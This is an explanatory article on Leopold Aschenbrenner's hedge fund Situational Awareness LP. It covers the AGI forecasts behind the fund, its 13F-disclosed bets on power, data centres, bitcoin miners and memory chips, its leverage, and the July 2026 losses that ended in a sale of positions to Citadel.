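# Situational Awareness LP: Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI hedge fund and its bets

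## The fund, its backers and the forecasts it invests on

Situational Awareness LP is an investment firm in San Francisco that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, founded in 2024. It runs a hedge fund, a private pool of money that can borrow, bet on falling prices and trade options. His long essay *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead* sets out the forecasts behind the fund. The firm reported a return of 439% after fees for the first half of 2026. In July 2026 it lost about 67% and sold most of its listed stocks to the investment group Citadel to repay its lenders. Whether the forecasts were right, whether the investments made money and whether Aschenbrenner judged the risk well are separate questions.

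Aschenbrenner grew up in Germany, entered Columbia University at 15 and graduated top of his class at 19, according to Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy...*. He worked for the FTX Future Fund, a charity founded by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, until Bankman-Fried's exchange collapsed in November 2022. In 2023 he joined OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems far more capable than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, citing a leak of internal information. Aschenbrenner says he had shared a brainstorming document on safety with three outside researchers, which he called normal practice there, and that he was really fired over a memo criticising the company's security. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to the dismissal. Two months after he was fired, he published the 165-page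 essay and announced the fund.

### The forecasts

The investment case starts from a forecast of AI's capabilities. In the essay's opening chapter, *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner wrote that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning models that can do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, was "strikingly plausible" by 2027.

Aschenbrenner made his forecast by extending trend lines. The computing power used to train leading models had grown by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold, and better algorithms had contributed about as much again. Over four years each trend gives a factor of 100, and the two together give 10,000. He thought computing power could plausibly grow a thousandfold instead of a hundredfold, which would give his headline figure of about 100,000. He expected another jump like the one from OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-4 in 2023. He also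 expected developers to give models tools and remove other handicaps, until a chatbot became closer to a "drop-in remote worker". He saw a shortage of internet text to train on as the main threat to the trend, but thought developers would probably find a way around it.

In a later chapter, *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, Aschenbrenner converted the trend into dollars and electricity. A training cluster is the collection of chips, with its building and power supply, on which a developer trains a model. He took the GPT-4 cluster as equivalent to about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At $25,000 a chip, with chips making up half the cost, that cluster would cost $500 million, and at one kilowatt per chip it would draw 10 megawatts. A cluster 10,000 times larger would cost $5 trillion at the same prices. He assumed that each dollar would buy about 35% more computing every year, which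 lowers the 2030 cost to around $1 trillion. He called all of these numbers rough.

| Year | Cost of the largest training cluster | Power for that cluster | World AI investment in that year | Power for all AI, as a share of US electricity production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | billions of dollars | 0.1 gigawatts | about $150 billion | 1–2% |
| 2026 | tens of billions | 1 gigawatt | about $500 billion | 5% |
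| 2028 | hundreds of billions | 10 gigawatts | about $2 trillion | 20% |
| 2030 | over $1 trillion | 100 gigawatts | about $8 trillion | 100% |

The last column compares worldwide AI demand with American supply only for scale, because Aschenbrenner did not expect all the clusters to be in the United States.

Spending on this scale needs revenue to sustain it, and Aschenbrenner estimated that a large technology company would have $100 billion a year in AI revenue by about the middle of 2026. He got this figure by extending ("very naively", in his words) the growth in OpenAI's reported revenue, which had doubled in six months, from an annual rate of $1 billion in August 2023 to $2 billion in February 2024. As a check, he calculated that Microsoft would take in about $140 billion a year if a third of the roughly 350 million paid subscribers to Microsoft Office paid $100 a month for an AI add-on.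 He accepted that investment runs ahead of revenue, because clusters take years to plan and build, and that the boom lasts only while each round of spending pays off. He also allowed that companies might be slow to fit early models into their work, which would delay the revenue. An investor who has borrowed heavily can lose as much from such a delay as from a wrong forecast.

Electricity was the limit he stressed most. American generation had grown by barely 5% in a decade, spare capacity was scarce, and a large nuclear plant takes about ten years to build. He preferred natural gas, estimating that gas plants for a 100-gigawatt cluster would cost about $100 billion and that the most efficient type could be built in about two years. He worried less about the supply of processors, because AI used less than a tenth of the most advanced production at TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer. Supply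 was tighter for high-bandwidth memory and for the advanced packaging that joins memory to the processor.

### From forecast to strategy

Aschenbrenner ended the chapter on clusters by leaving the implications for Nvidia and TSMC shares "as an exercise for the reader", adding that the market was not close to reflecting them. In a footnote, he said he expected Nvidia's 2025 revenue to be more than $200 billion, while Wall Street estimated perhaps $120 billion to $130 billion.

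The fund trades on such gaps. If models improve with computing power, and customers pay for the improvement, developers will keep ordering clusters. Clusters need chips, memory, buildings and electricity, and suppliers cannot expand quickly, so they can sell everything they make at good prices. If their share prices still reflect expectations of slower growth, the shares are underpriced. The fund therefore takes long positions in them, which gain when the price rises. In March 2026, Goldman (2026), in *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies*, described the pattern in the fund's disclosures as a bet on electricity and computing capacity over the companies that build AI models.

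The other half of the strategy follows from the forecast of a drop-in remote worker, an AI system that can do an office job. Such a system would threaten firms that sell software to office workers. According to The Free Press, the fund took short positions, which gain when a price falls, in software companies such as Intuit because it expected AI models to displace them soon.

The step from demand to share price is the weakest part of this reasoning. An investor can forecast electricity use correctly and earn nothing if others made the same forecast and share prices already reflect it. Shortages also end, so an investor who bets on one has to be right about how long it will last. Aschenbrenner described packaging and memory production as comparatively easy to expand.

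One of the fund's investors, who runs a large hedge fund himself, told Goldman he had asked Aschenbrenner why he hadn't started a venture capital fund, which buys stakes in private start-ups and holds them for years. That seemed the more obvious choice for someone with his background. Aschenbrenner answered that AGI would affect the world economy so broadly that only the most liquid markets could capture the whole effect. Listed markets also make it practical to bet against companies, which a venture fund can rarely do. Sholto Douglas, a friend who works at the AI developer Anthropic, told Goldman that another motive was to become a credible voice in finance. That fits an early description by chanamessinger, on the Effective Altruism Forum, of the venture as a cross between a hedge fund and a think tank.

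### Backers, staff and registration

The fund's first money came from people in the technology business. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel, introducing Aschenbrenner on a podcast in June 2024, named four "anchor" investors, whose early commitments get a fund started: the brothers Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe; Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the software platform GitHub; and Daniel Gross, Friedman's investing partner. Patrick Collison had reportedly met Aschenbrenner at a dinner in 2021, and Friedman got in touch after reading one of his blog posts in 2023. According to the Swiss financial group Syz Group, the fund launched with $225 million.

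Founders, family offices, institutions and endowments followed, and the trading firm Jane Street reportedly invested later. A spokesperson said Aschenbrenner had put almost all of his own wealth into the fund. Many investors agreed to lock up their money for years, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that PYMNTS cited in *Ex-OpenAI Prodigy Turns $1.5B Hedge Fund Into AI Bet*. A lock-up keeps investors from withdrawing after a bad month, but it doesn't restrict lenders.

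Aschenbrenner hired Carl Shulman, an AI forecaster who had once worked at Peter Thiel's hedge fund, Clarium Capital, as director of research. He had already credited Shulman, in a footnote to the essay, with explaining why AI would strain power supplies before it strained chip factories. Smartphones account for close to half of the demand for leading-edge chips and are idle most of the time, while data centres run continuously near full power. Graham Duncan, a veteran hedge fund investor, put in his own money and became an adviser.

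Situational Awareness LP says on its website that it builds a broad picture of AI development and uses it to find both winners and companies that AI will disrupt. It registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 24 February 2025, according to FINTRX's data profile *Situational Awareness LP*, which lists eight employees. An older profile, Fintool's *Situational Awareness LP*, lists about four. The firm charges a percentage of assets and a share of profits.

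Its main fund is called Situational Awareness Partners LP. According to the April 2026 regulatory disclosure, reproduced in HedgeFundsList's *Situational Awareness Partners LP*, the fund had 81 owners and a minimum investment of $5 million. KPMG audited it. Its prime brokers, the banks that lend to a hedge fund against its holdings, were Goldman Sachs, Bank of America, JPMorgan and Citigroup.

### How to read a 13F filing

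Outsiders learn about the fund's holdings mainly from Form 13F, a quarterly disclosure that the SEC requires from managers who control at least $100 million of certain US-listed securities. The firm's *Form 13F-HR* (2025) covers its holdings on 31 December 2024. Managers have 45 days after the end of a quarter to file, and a fund can change its whole portfolio in that time. The deadline for holdings on 30 June 2026 was 14 August, two weeks after the end of July, when the fund lost most of its value.

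The SEC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Form 13F* (2026) tells managers to omit short positions from the form and not to subtract them from long ones. A fund that owns $500 million of a stock and has sold short another $500 million of it therefore reports a $500 million holding, although its net bet is zero. The form also excludes shares that trade only on foreign exchanges, cash, stakes in private companies and swaps, which are contracts in which a bank pays the fund any gain on a share and the fund pays the bank any loss, without the fund owning the share.

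A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price until a set date, and it gains value when the share price rises. A put option is the right to sell on the same terms, and it gains value when the price falls. 13F filings include many of the options a manager has bought, but not swaps or options the manager has sold. Goldman wrote that the filings exclude derivatives, a class of contracts that includes options, but Goldman's own profile cites about $459 million of Intel calls from one of the fund's filings.

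That figure is the market value of the shares the calls cover, not what the calls cost. Managers report options at this notional value, which Formthirteen's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines as the number of contracts times 100 shares per contract times the share price.

Suppose a company's shares trade at $100 and a fund buys 100,000 put contracts, covering 10 million shares. The fund's 13F lists the position at $1 billion. If the puts allow the fund to sell at $80 within three months, they might cost only $2 per share, because the price would have to fall by a fifth before that right was worth using. The total cost would then be $20 million, or 2% of the reported value. If the shares stay above $80 until the puts expire, the fund loses only that $20 million. If the shares drop to $60, the puts pay $20 a share, or $200 million, but the reported value falls to $600 million, the value of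 10 million shares at $60. Readers cannot work out the cost from the form, because it does not list the exercise price, the expiry date or the price paid.

The distortion is large for this fund. Its 13F for March 2026 totals $13.68 billion, and options make up 71.8% of that, according to Blarkad's *Situational Awareness Partners LP*. Without them, the total is about $3.9 billion.

### How large the firm was

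Reports of the firm's size rest on several different measures, which explains how figures a few weeks apart can differ by billions.

| Date | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $225 million | Money behind the launch (Syz Group) |
| October 2025 | over $1.5 billion | Assets under management, the money the firm runs (Goldman) |
| End of 2025 | about $5.5 billion | US holdings on the 13F (Goldman) |
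| March 2026 | $13.68 billion | 13F total, with options at notional value (Blarkad) |
| April 2026 | $9.3 billion | Regulatory assets, before subtracting debts (HedgeFundsList) |
| June 2026 | over $20 billion | Assets under management in press reports |

The $9.3 billion is the most reliable of the 2026 figures because it comes from a regulatory disclosure with a set definition, but it includes borrowed money. A fund with $3.1 billion of its own capital and $6.2 billion of loans would report the same total as a fund with $9.3 billion and no debt. The June figure is comparable only if it treats borrowing the same way. Such totals also don't show how much of the growth came from investment gains and how much from new deposits and loans. The same caution applies to the $45 billion peak that Roytburg (2026) gave in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*, since the fund was heavily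 in debt by then.

Data sites and news reports often present 13F totals as assets under management. Fintool, for example, shows "$2B AUM" beside the filing for June 2025, a figure that is probably the value of the reported holdings. A 13F total overstates the assets of a fund that holds many options and understates those of a fund that keeps its money in foreign shares or cash.

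## The disclosed bets, from power and data centres to memory chips

Situational Awareness LP filed seven 13F reports for the quarters ending December 2024 through June 2026, under SEC filer number 2045724. The reported totals grew from $255 million to $20.24 billion. They include puts as well as shares, so the table lists the two separately. The 2024 and 2025 rows come from the blogger kiankyars (2026), who copied out every line of those filings. The March 2026 row combines figures from the data sites Blarkad and InsiderSet, and the June row comes from HoldingsIntel's *Situational Awareness LP*.

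| Holdings on | Shares ($ million) | Calls, notional | Puts, notional | 13F total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2024 | 255 | 0 | 0 | 255 |
| 31 March 2025 | 546 | 460 | 0 | 1,006 |
| 30 June 2025 | 1,100 | 453 | 570 | 2,123 |
| 30 September 2025 | 2,243 | 1,008 | 887 | 4,138 |
| 31 December 2025 | 3,914 | 1,594 | 9 | 5,517 |
| 31 March 2026 | 3,856 | 1,362 | 8,459 | 13,677 |
| 30 June 2026 | about 20,200 | about 44 | about 0 | 20,242 |

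The jump in the total in March 2026 came entirely from puts. Without them, the total would have fallen from $5.51 billion to $5.22 billion. DaveManuel.com's *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026) attributes about a third of that quarter's growth to new money and the rest to rising prices, which cannot be right for this total.

Shares made up almost all of the June 2026 total, and their value had grown fivefold in three months. By 10 March the main fund had raised $1.76 billion from 93 investors, according to kiankyars. Unless deposits surged that spring, most of the June holdings came from investment gains and borrowed money.

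### 2025: power, data centres and bitcoin miners

The first filing listed six companies. The largest position was $87 million in Marvell, a chip designer. Three of the others were electricity producers (Vistra, Talen and Constellation), and the remaining two, Vertiv and Modine, make cooling and power equipment for data centres.

By March 2025 the fund's largest position was call options on Intel, covering 20.2 million shares with a notional value of $460 million. Intel had fallen behind in AI chips. In a Motley Fool article that Finviz carried in September 2025, Adam Levy linked the calls to Aschenbrenner's view of AI as a matter of national security, since Intel was the only American company making leading-edge chips for others. The US government agreed to buy 9.9% of Intel in August 2025.

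The fund's Intel calls covered the same number of shares at all four quarter-ends of 2025, while Intel's price rose from about $23 to $37. Residual Research's *The Fund That Read Its Own Essay* (2026) concludes that the fund never changed the position. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the filings omit expiry dates and the fund could have replaced old calls with new ones on the same number of shares. The profit can't be calculated from the filings either, because it depends on what the fund paid for the calls. The fund no longer held the calls by March 2026.

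The power holdings changed more. The fund's Vistra stake grew to $252 million by September 2025, but by December the fund had sold it, along with its stakes in the other two electricity producers. It was still betting on a shortage of electricity, but now through Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells that generate electricity at the data centre, so customers need not wait for a grid connection. The fund's Bloom shares went from $44 million in September to $876 million in December, when they were its largest single line.

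CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, was the largest position in December if shares and calls are added together, at $1.21 billion, or 22% of the total. The fund had bought a small stake early in 2025, sold it by June and bought in again in the third quarter. In the fourth quarter, CoreWeave's share price fell by almost half, from about $137 to $72. The fund increased its shareholding by half that quarter and raised the number of shares its calls covered from 2.3 million to 10.8 million. The filings don't distinguish old calls from new ones, so they don't show how much the fund lost on the calls it held before the fall.

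#### The Core Scientific stake

Core Scientific, a bitcoin miner that leases data-centre space to CoreWeave, is the only company for which the filings show dated trades as well as quarter-end holdings. An investor who owns more than 5% of a listed US company has to disclose the stake. The fund did so on Schedule 13D, which is longer than Schedule 13G, the form available to investors who do not mean to influence the company.

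Situational Awareness LP disclosed in its *SCHEDULE 13D* (2025), dated 19 August, that it had paid $213.2 million for 17.7 million shares in Core Scientific, or 5.8% of the company. It paid $13.19 to $14.90 a share for those it bought in July and August. The fund wrote that it had bought the shares because it believed they were "undervalued". It said it had "no present plan or proposal" for the company, but reserved the right to recommend actions, including mergers and asset sales, to managers, directors and other shareholders. Such wording is standard, so by itself it is weak evidence of an activist campaign.

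The fund sold 1.6 million Core Scientific shares the day after filing, then began buying again on 9 September. It added about 8.6 million shares in the first two weeks of October. Situational Awareness LP's *SCHEDULE 13D/A* (2025), the amended form, reports that by 14 October the fund held 28.8 million shares, or 9.4% of the company, and had spent $362.1 million in total. The Energy Mag's *Situational Awareness Raises Core Scientific Stake to 9.4%* (2025) noted that Core Scientific's shareholders were due to vote on 30 October on a merger with CoreWeave. At the end of September the fund owned $563 million of CoreWeave shares and $362 million of Core Scientific shares, so a higher merger price would have helped its Core Scientific holding at some expense to its CoreWeave holding. The fund did not disclose how it would vote, and the shareholders rejected the merger.

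The fund kept most of the stake until the following summer. Situational Awareness LP's *SCHEDULE 13D/A* (2026) shows that it still owned 8.1% on 15 July 2026 and 4.4% on 4 August. The Energy Mag's *Citadel Discloses Bigger Core Scientific Position After Situational’s $226 Million Sale* (2026) reported that the fund had sold two equal blocks of 5.76 million shares for a total of $226 million.

#### Why bitcoin miners

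At the end of 2025 the fund owned about $1.35 billion of shares in nine companies that mined bitcoin or had built sites for miners, roughly a third of its reported shares by value. Its largest holdings among the nine were Core Scientific, IREN and Applied Digital.

Electricity is a bitcoin miner's main running cost. Miners spent years securing land, substations and large grid connections to get cheap power, and AI data centres need the same things. A developer building on a new site can wait years for a grid connection, while a miner can remove its machines and lease the site to an AI company. If electricity is the bottleneck for AI, as Aschenbrenner argued in his essay, the connection may be worth more than the bitcoin business. The fund could profit both from the rent these companies earn and from investors starting to value them by their power capacity.

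AI servers need stronger cooling, backup power and fast network links that a bitcoin mine can do without, so a miner converting its site has to raise a lot of money before it collects any rent. Until it signs a tenant, its share price tends to follow the price of bitcoin.

The fund bought more shares in bitcoin miners in early 2026, raising its holding in CleanSpark from 1.6 million shares to 12.3 million and nearly doubling its holding in Riot Platforms. The Energy Mag's *Situational Awareness Deepens AI Power Bets, Adds Bitcoin Miners* (2026) also reported a new stake in HIVE Digital Technologies. But the fund sold all its shares in two other miners, Cipher and Hut 8, so it was choosing among miners.

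### March 2026: $8.46 billion of puts

The filing for 31 March 2026, which the SEC published on 18 May, disclosed puts on ten companies and on the VanEck Semiconductor ETF, which holds chip stocks. Situational Awareness also held calls on two of the ten companies. The table, based on InsiderSet's listing, shows every option position above $150 million.

| Company or fund | Puts, notional ($ million) | Calls, notional ($ million) |
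|---|---|---|
| VanEck Semiconductor ETF | 2,043 | – |
| Nvidia | 1,568 | – |
| Oracle | 1,073 | – |
| Broadcom | 1,006 | – |
| AMD | 969 | – |
| Micron | 584 | 422 |
| TSMC | 535 | 355 |
| ASML | 494 | – |
| Sandisk | – | 389 |
| Intel | 159 | – |

Oracle is a software and cloud company, so not quite all of this was a position on chips. InsiderSet and DaveManuel.com both label the number of shares covered as "contracts", which overstates the number of contracts a hundredfold but doesn't affect the dollar figures.

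The fund had held puts before March 2026, though some coverage treated them as a new departure. In June 2025 it held puts on the VanEck fund with a notional value of $570 million, or 27% of the 13F total. In the September 2025 filing, kiankyars found puts worth $887 million on Nvidia, Broadcom, TSMC, Micron, CoreWeave and the VanEck fund, and Residual Research lists the same six. By December the fund had dropped them all and held only a small put on Infosys, an Indian IT services company. Comparing March 2026 with only the previous quarter would therefore show almost no earlier puts.

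Errors in secondary sources added to the confusion. InsiderSet's page for September 2025 omits the CoreWeave puts and labels the chip fund a gold-mining fund. The data site SmartMoneyDB lists the June 2025 puts as shares. Goldman named the VanEck fund among Situational Awareness's large holdings in 2025 without mentioning that the position was a bet against it.

#### What the puts were for

Hedge Fund Alpha's *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s Q1 2026 13F* (2026) called the puts a bet against AI chips, and a commentator quoted by DaveManuel.com thought Aschenbrenner might have "called the top". The size of the puts at first seems to support these readings, since their notional value was more than twice the value of all the shares the fund reported.

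However, notional value is a poor guide to how much the puts could offset losses. A put with an exercise price far below the current share price gains little when the share falls by 1%. If the fund's puts gained a tenth as much as a short position of the same size, they would have offset losses on only about $850 million of shares. If their exercise prices were close to the market price, they would have offset losses on several times that amount.

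The puts could also have been insurance. Bloom, CoreWeave and the miners all depend on the same spending that supports Nvidia. If technology companies cut their budgets, all these shares would probably fall, and gains on the puts would offset some of the loss. Levy read the June 2025 puts as probable protection for the fund's positions in Intel and Broadcom. DaveManuel.com mostly takes the same view of the larger set in March 2026.

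DaveManuel.com also describes a bet on relative prices. It says Aschenbrenner still expected the boom to continue, but thought the shares of Nvidia, Broadcom, AMD and Oracle already reflected it, while shares of companies supplying power, sites and storage did not. The calls on Micron, TSMC and Sandisk fit poorly with a simple bet on falling chip stocks. Hedgeweek described the options as a mix of protection and bets on rising prices.

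Insurance and a relative bet can overlap. For example, suppose a fund owns $100 of power-company shares and pays $8 for a put that lets it sell $100 of chip shares at today's price.

- If power shares fall 10% and chip shares fall 30%, the fund makes $12, because the put pays $30.
- If power shares rise 30% and chip shares rise 10%, it makes $22.
- If power shares fall 30% while chip shares rise 10%, it loses $38, because the put pays nothing.

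The puts protect the fund in a general fall, but not if its own holdings fall alone.

The filing shows which companies the puts covered and how many shares. It doesn't reveal the fund's net position, because it omits the terms of the options and any short positions. Even the puts and calls on Micron are ambiguous. DaveManuel.com reads them as a bet on a large move in either direction, but depending on the exercise prices, they could instead be a bet on a rise with some protection against a fall.

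Alongside the puts, the fund held $3.9 billion of shares, mostly in companies that needed AI spending to grow, so it is unlikely that Aschenbrenner expected the boom to end. Three months later the puts were gone and the fund owned billions of dollars of chip stocks. The puts were therefore more likely protection, or a short-term bet that he gave up, than a sign of a lasting belief that the sector would fall. Either way, the timing was poor, because chip stocks had rallied hard by the time the filing appeared in mid-May and any puts the fund still held had probably lost much of their value.

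### June 2026: the turn to memory

On 30 June 2026, two memory companies made up 55.6% of the reported total. The fund held $5.7 billion of Sandisk, which makes flash memory for storing data, and $5.6 billion of Micron, which also makes the fast working memory that AI processors use. The next largest holdings were Bloom at $1.9 billion, TSMC at $1.3 billion and Nebius, an AI cloud company new to the portfolio, at $1.2 billion. CoreWeave's share had fallen from 22% in December, including calls, to 3.7%, and Core Scientific's had fallen from 7.6% to 3.3%.

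The fund's Sandisk position began at $13 million of shares in September 2025 and grew to $250 million by December and $724 million by March. Between March and June, the fund increased its holding from 1.1 million shares to 2.5 million, while the price more than tripled. In the same quarter, it went from a token number of Micron shares to 4.8 million, and Micron's price also more than tripled. The fund may have acquired some of the Micron shares by exercising calls it held in March, at prices well below the market, but the 13F doesn't distinguish such shares from ordinary purchases.

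AI systems need memory to run models and store data, so the purchases fit the general idea of buying whatever is scarce. They fit the essay less well, because Aschenbrenner had stressed electricity above every other limit and described memory production as comparatively easy to expand. Holding memory shares after they had tripled was a bet that the shortage would continue despite the industry's efforts to end it. Sandisk and Micron depend on the same cycle of memory prices, so owning both gave the fund little diversification.

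The fund's holdings changed quickly, even though it was built on a forecast running to 2030. HoldingsIntel puts the average holding period at two quarters. Some of the apparent turnover comes from a name change, because the site counts the miner Bitfarms as sold and Keel Infrastructure, its new name, as newly bought. But by the end of March the fund had sold its position in the optical-component maker Lumentum, which was worth $479 million in December.

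The fund's 13F for 30 June appeared in mid-August, after it had sold most of its listed stocks. Until then, the latest public filing showed its holdings on 31 March, which included $8.46 billion of puts and only $724 million of Sandisk shares. Before the July losses, outsiders could not have learned from the 13Fs how far the fund had moved into memory chips.

### Holdings outside the filings

The shares in the December 2025 filing were worth $3.9 billion, while the firm reported $9.3 billion of gross assets to regulators the following spring. Even allowing for the different dates and the cost of the options, a large part of the fund's assets was probably outside the scope of the 13F.

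One such holding was SK Hynix, a South Korean memory chip maker whose shares trade in Seoul, so the fund's bet on memory was larger than its 13F shows.

The filings also omitted the fund's short positions in Intuit and other software companies. These shorts should have gained if AI displaced office software, even while the hardware shares struggled. The most similar position in the 13Fs is the put on Infosys, which had a notional value of $9 million in December 2025 and $7 million in March. It is too small to indicate the size of the other software shorts.

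The third was a private stake in Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, with an estimated value of $5 billion, equal to about a quarter of the June 13F total. The stake is an exception to the fund's commonly described focus on infrastructure over the companies that build models, and to Aschenbrenner's stated preference for liquid markets. A private stake has no daily price, so the $5 billion is much less certain than the value of the Micron shares. Selling one also usually takes time and may need the company's consent, so the fund could not have raised cash from it as quickly.

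### Reported returns to June 2026

The published returns cover overlapping periods, and readers can easily confuse them.

| Period | Reported return | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 47% after fees | *Wall Street Journal*, as cited by Residual Research |
| January–May 2026 | about 270% | Press reports |
| January–June 2026 | 439% after fees | The firm |
| Launch to mid-2026 | over 1,000% | Press reports |

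The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, returned 6% in the first half of 2025. Residual Research also mentions an unverified return of 100% for all of 2025.

The 439% return covers the first six months of 2026, so $100 invested on 1 January had become $539 by 30 June. SpotGamma's *Anatomy of a Margin Call* refers to "a 439% year", and others could mistake the figure for the return since launch. If the figure of over 1,000% since launch also runs to the end of June, $100 invested at launch had become more than $1,100. The fund must then have roughly doubled investors' money before 2026, which agrees with the unverified figure for 2025.

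Outsiders cannot work out any of these numbers from the 13Fs. The fund's first audit covered 1 November 2024 to 31 December 2025, according to kiankyars, so it excludes the largest gains, which came later. If the 270% is also after fees, the two figures for 2026 imply a gain of about 46% in June alone.

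## The July 2026 losses and the sale to Citadel

Borrowed money enlarged the fund's gains in the first half of 2026 and its losses in July, when it also gave the fund's lenders the power to demand sales.

### Leverage and margin calls

Leverage is the value of a fund's positions divided by its own capital. Suppose a fund has $100 of capital, borrows $200 from its prime brokers and buys $300 of stock, so its leverage is 3. If the stock falls 10%, the holding is worth $270. The fund still owes $200, so its capital has shrunk to $70 and its leverage has risen to almost 3.9. To get back to 3, it has to cut its holding to $210 by selling $60 of stock, more than a fifth of the $270.

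Prime brokers require a borrower's capital to stay above a certain share of its holdings. If the stock in the example falls by a sixth, to $250, the fund has $50 of capital, or 20% of its holdings. At that level a lender might make a margin call, and the fund would have to add cash or sell holdings. If the stock falls by a third, to $200, it is worth only what the fund owes, and investors have nothing left.

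Short positions can add to the strain. A fund that shorts a stock sells borrowed shares and has to buy them back later. If the price rises, the fund loses money and the position gets bigger, whereas a losing long position shrinks.

Most reports put the fund's leverage at three to four times, but they confuse the ratio of assets to capital with the ratio of borrowing to capital. Roytburg, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, described leverage of three to four times as borrowing three to four dollars for every dollar of capital. If leverage is the ratio of assets to capital, a fund with leverage of 3 borrows only $2 per dollar of capital, and a 33% fall in its assets wipes it out. A fund that borrows $4 per dollar of capital has leverage of 5, and a 20% fall wipes it out. *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* (Son, 2026), published by CNBC, reported "400% leverage", which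 is ambiguous in the same way.

Two other figures support the lower end of the range. Interactive Brokers relayed a report that the fund had $3 billion under management at the start of 2026, and the firm reported gross assets of $9.3 billion in its April regulatory disclosure. If the $3 billion was investors' capital and the dates roughly match, leverage was about 3.1 times.

### From the 24 July letter to the sale

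In July 2026, semiconductor stocks had their worst month since 2002. By 30 July, Nebius, Sandisk, Micron and CoreWeave had each fallen more than 35% that month, according to *Star AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner is unwinding trades after steep losses* (Faber, 2026). Shares of the software companies the fund had sold short, such as Adobe and Salesforce, rose. The Free Press put both the fall and the rise at about 30% within two weeks.

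The S&P 500 stayed near its record high throughout, so insurance against a general market fall would have paid little. The sharp fall was in momentum trading, in which investors buy recent winners and short recent losers, expecting the winners to keep winning. BigGo Finance's *Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Posts 65% Q3 Loss but Remains Up 88.5%* (2026) cites a Morgan Stanley momentum index that fell 17.4% in four trading days, its worst such drop on record. Puts on chip stocks might have helped, but the fund had dropped the $8.46 billion of puts it reported in March.

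On 24 July, Aschenbrenner wrote to investors that the fund had "not been immune" to the sell-off. He called it one of the best buying opportunities since early 2025 and, in a postscript, invited clients to add cash on 1 August. The *Financial Times* saw the letter, and The Next Web's *The man who wrote the AI-boom bible just got margin-called* described its contents. By 30 July, he had sold most of the portfolio.

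The fund's lenders were demanding more collateral. Aschenbrenner sold shares to provide it, which pushed prices down further and reduced the value of what he still held. Rivals made this worse by shorting stocks they believed he owned, expecting that he would have to sell. The latest public 13F showed positions in Sandisk and Micron on 31 March, but not how much the fund had added since. According to The Wall Street Journal's *צדו אותו* (2026), a Hebrew edition of the paper's account, traders also relied on rumours that the fund was selling its Anthropic stake and on unusual moves in the options market. Some traders were only trying to avoid losses, while others profited from the fall.

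By Wednesday 29 July, Aschenbrenner was also trying to raise cash from the fund's private holdings. Late that night, a group led by the investment firms Greenoaks and Sequoia agreed to buy $3.5 billion of the fund's Anthropic stake, according to 张's report on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, *华尔街“AI股神”7月单月亏67%，清仓后致信道歉*. The fund withdrew from the deal on Thursday morning. According to Ynetnews' *AI boom bet unravels*, a spokesperson said reports that the fund had reduced the stake were inaccurate. That is compatible with a sale that the two sides agreed to but never completed.

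The fund sold its listed stocks instead. Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Bank of America had been offering its long and short positions to firms large enough to take them in one trade. The hedge fund Millennium Management and the trading firm Jane Street both looked at the portfolio. Citadel heard of the trouble and called Aschenbrenner, who eventually spoke to its founder, Ken Griffin, according to NDTV. They reached a deal just before the market opened on Thursday 30 July.

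Citadel took over about $16 billion of positions for more than 10% below market value. If the $16 billion is their market value, the discount cost the fund's investors at least $1.6 billion. The fund also missed the start of a rebound, because SK Hynix and other stocks it had sold jumped the next day. It still owned 4.4% of Core Scientific on 4 August, although some reports said Citadel had bought its entire listed portfolio.

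Aschenbrenner used the cash to repay his lenders, and the fund's investors bore the July 2026 loss. Semafor compared the episode with Archegos, Bill Hwang's investment firm, which collapsed in 2021 after borrowing heavily to bet on a few stocks. The Archegos lenders that were slower to act took large losses, and Credit Suisse never recovered.

#### The 30 July letter

In a letter to investors that Thursday, Aschenbrenner wrote, "We let you down this month" (Sen and Saini, 2026, Reuters). The portfolio had lost 67% in July but was still up 80% for the year. He said the fund had removed all its leverage and had come "closer to permanent capital impairment than is acceptable to us". He took "full responsibility" and offered investors individual calls.

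Aschenbrenner said the firm had tried to stay within its risk limits, but that this became harder as prices moved quickly and buyers disappeared. He compared the trading against stocks associated with the fund to a bank run, in which "vulnerability" led to "more vulnerability". The comparison describes the last week well, although the run came from lenders and rival traders, since many of the fund's investors had agreed to lock-ups. The fund was exposed to those lenders and traders because it had borrowed heavily against a few volatile stocks. By November Aschenbrenner was blunter. He described an "arrogant West Coast attitude" at the firm to *The New Yorker*, then said, "But the market humbled us" (quoted in Varun, 2026, *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*).

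### How much money the fund lost

The reported percentages are consistent. An investment of $100 on 1 January would have grown to $539 by 30 June, and a 67% loss would then have reduced it to $178. That is a 78% gain for the year, close to the 80% in the letter.

The reported dollar amounts do not. Son's sources put the fund at $45 billion in early July and about $10 billion after the sale, a fall of 78%. A 67% loss gives a different end point or a different start:

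| Capital at the start of July | Loss at 67% | Capital left |
|---|---|---|
| $45 billion | $30 billion | $15 billion |
| $30 billion | $20 billion | $10 billion |

The fund told investors it had lost an estimated $30 billion, according to *The New Yorker*, as cited in *A 25-year-old AI investor lost $30 billion betting on AI* (Lutz, 2026). That figure supports the first row, and the $10 billion remainder supports the second. Other accounts put the loss at $35 billion, probably by subtracting $10 billion from $45 billion.

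The $45 billion may have included borrowed money, but $45 billion of holdings on $30 billion of capital is leverage of only 1.5, half the lowest reported figure. The loss would then have been $20 billion. The $10 billion may also have been a low estimate made hurriedly during the sale, since reports in November said the fund managed "more than" $10 billion. Withdrawals could explain part of the gap, though lock-ups limited them. The 67% may also describe only the main fund, while the dollar totals cover the whole firm.

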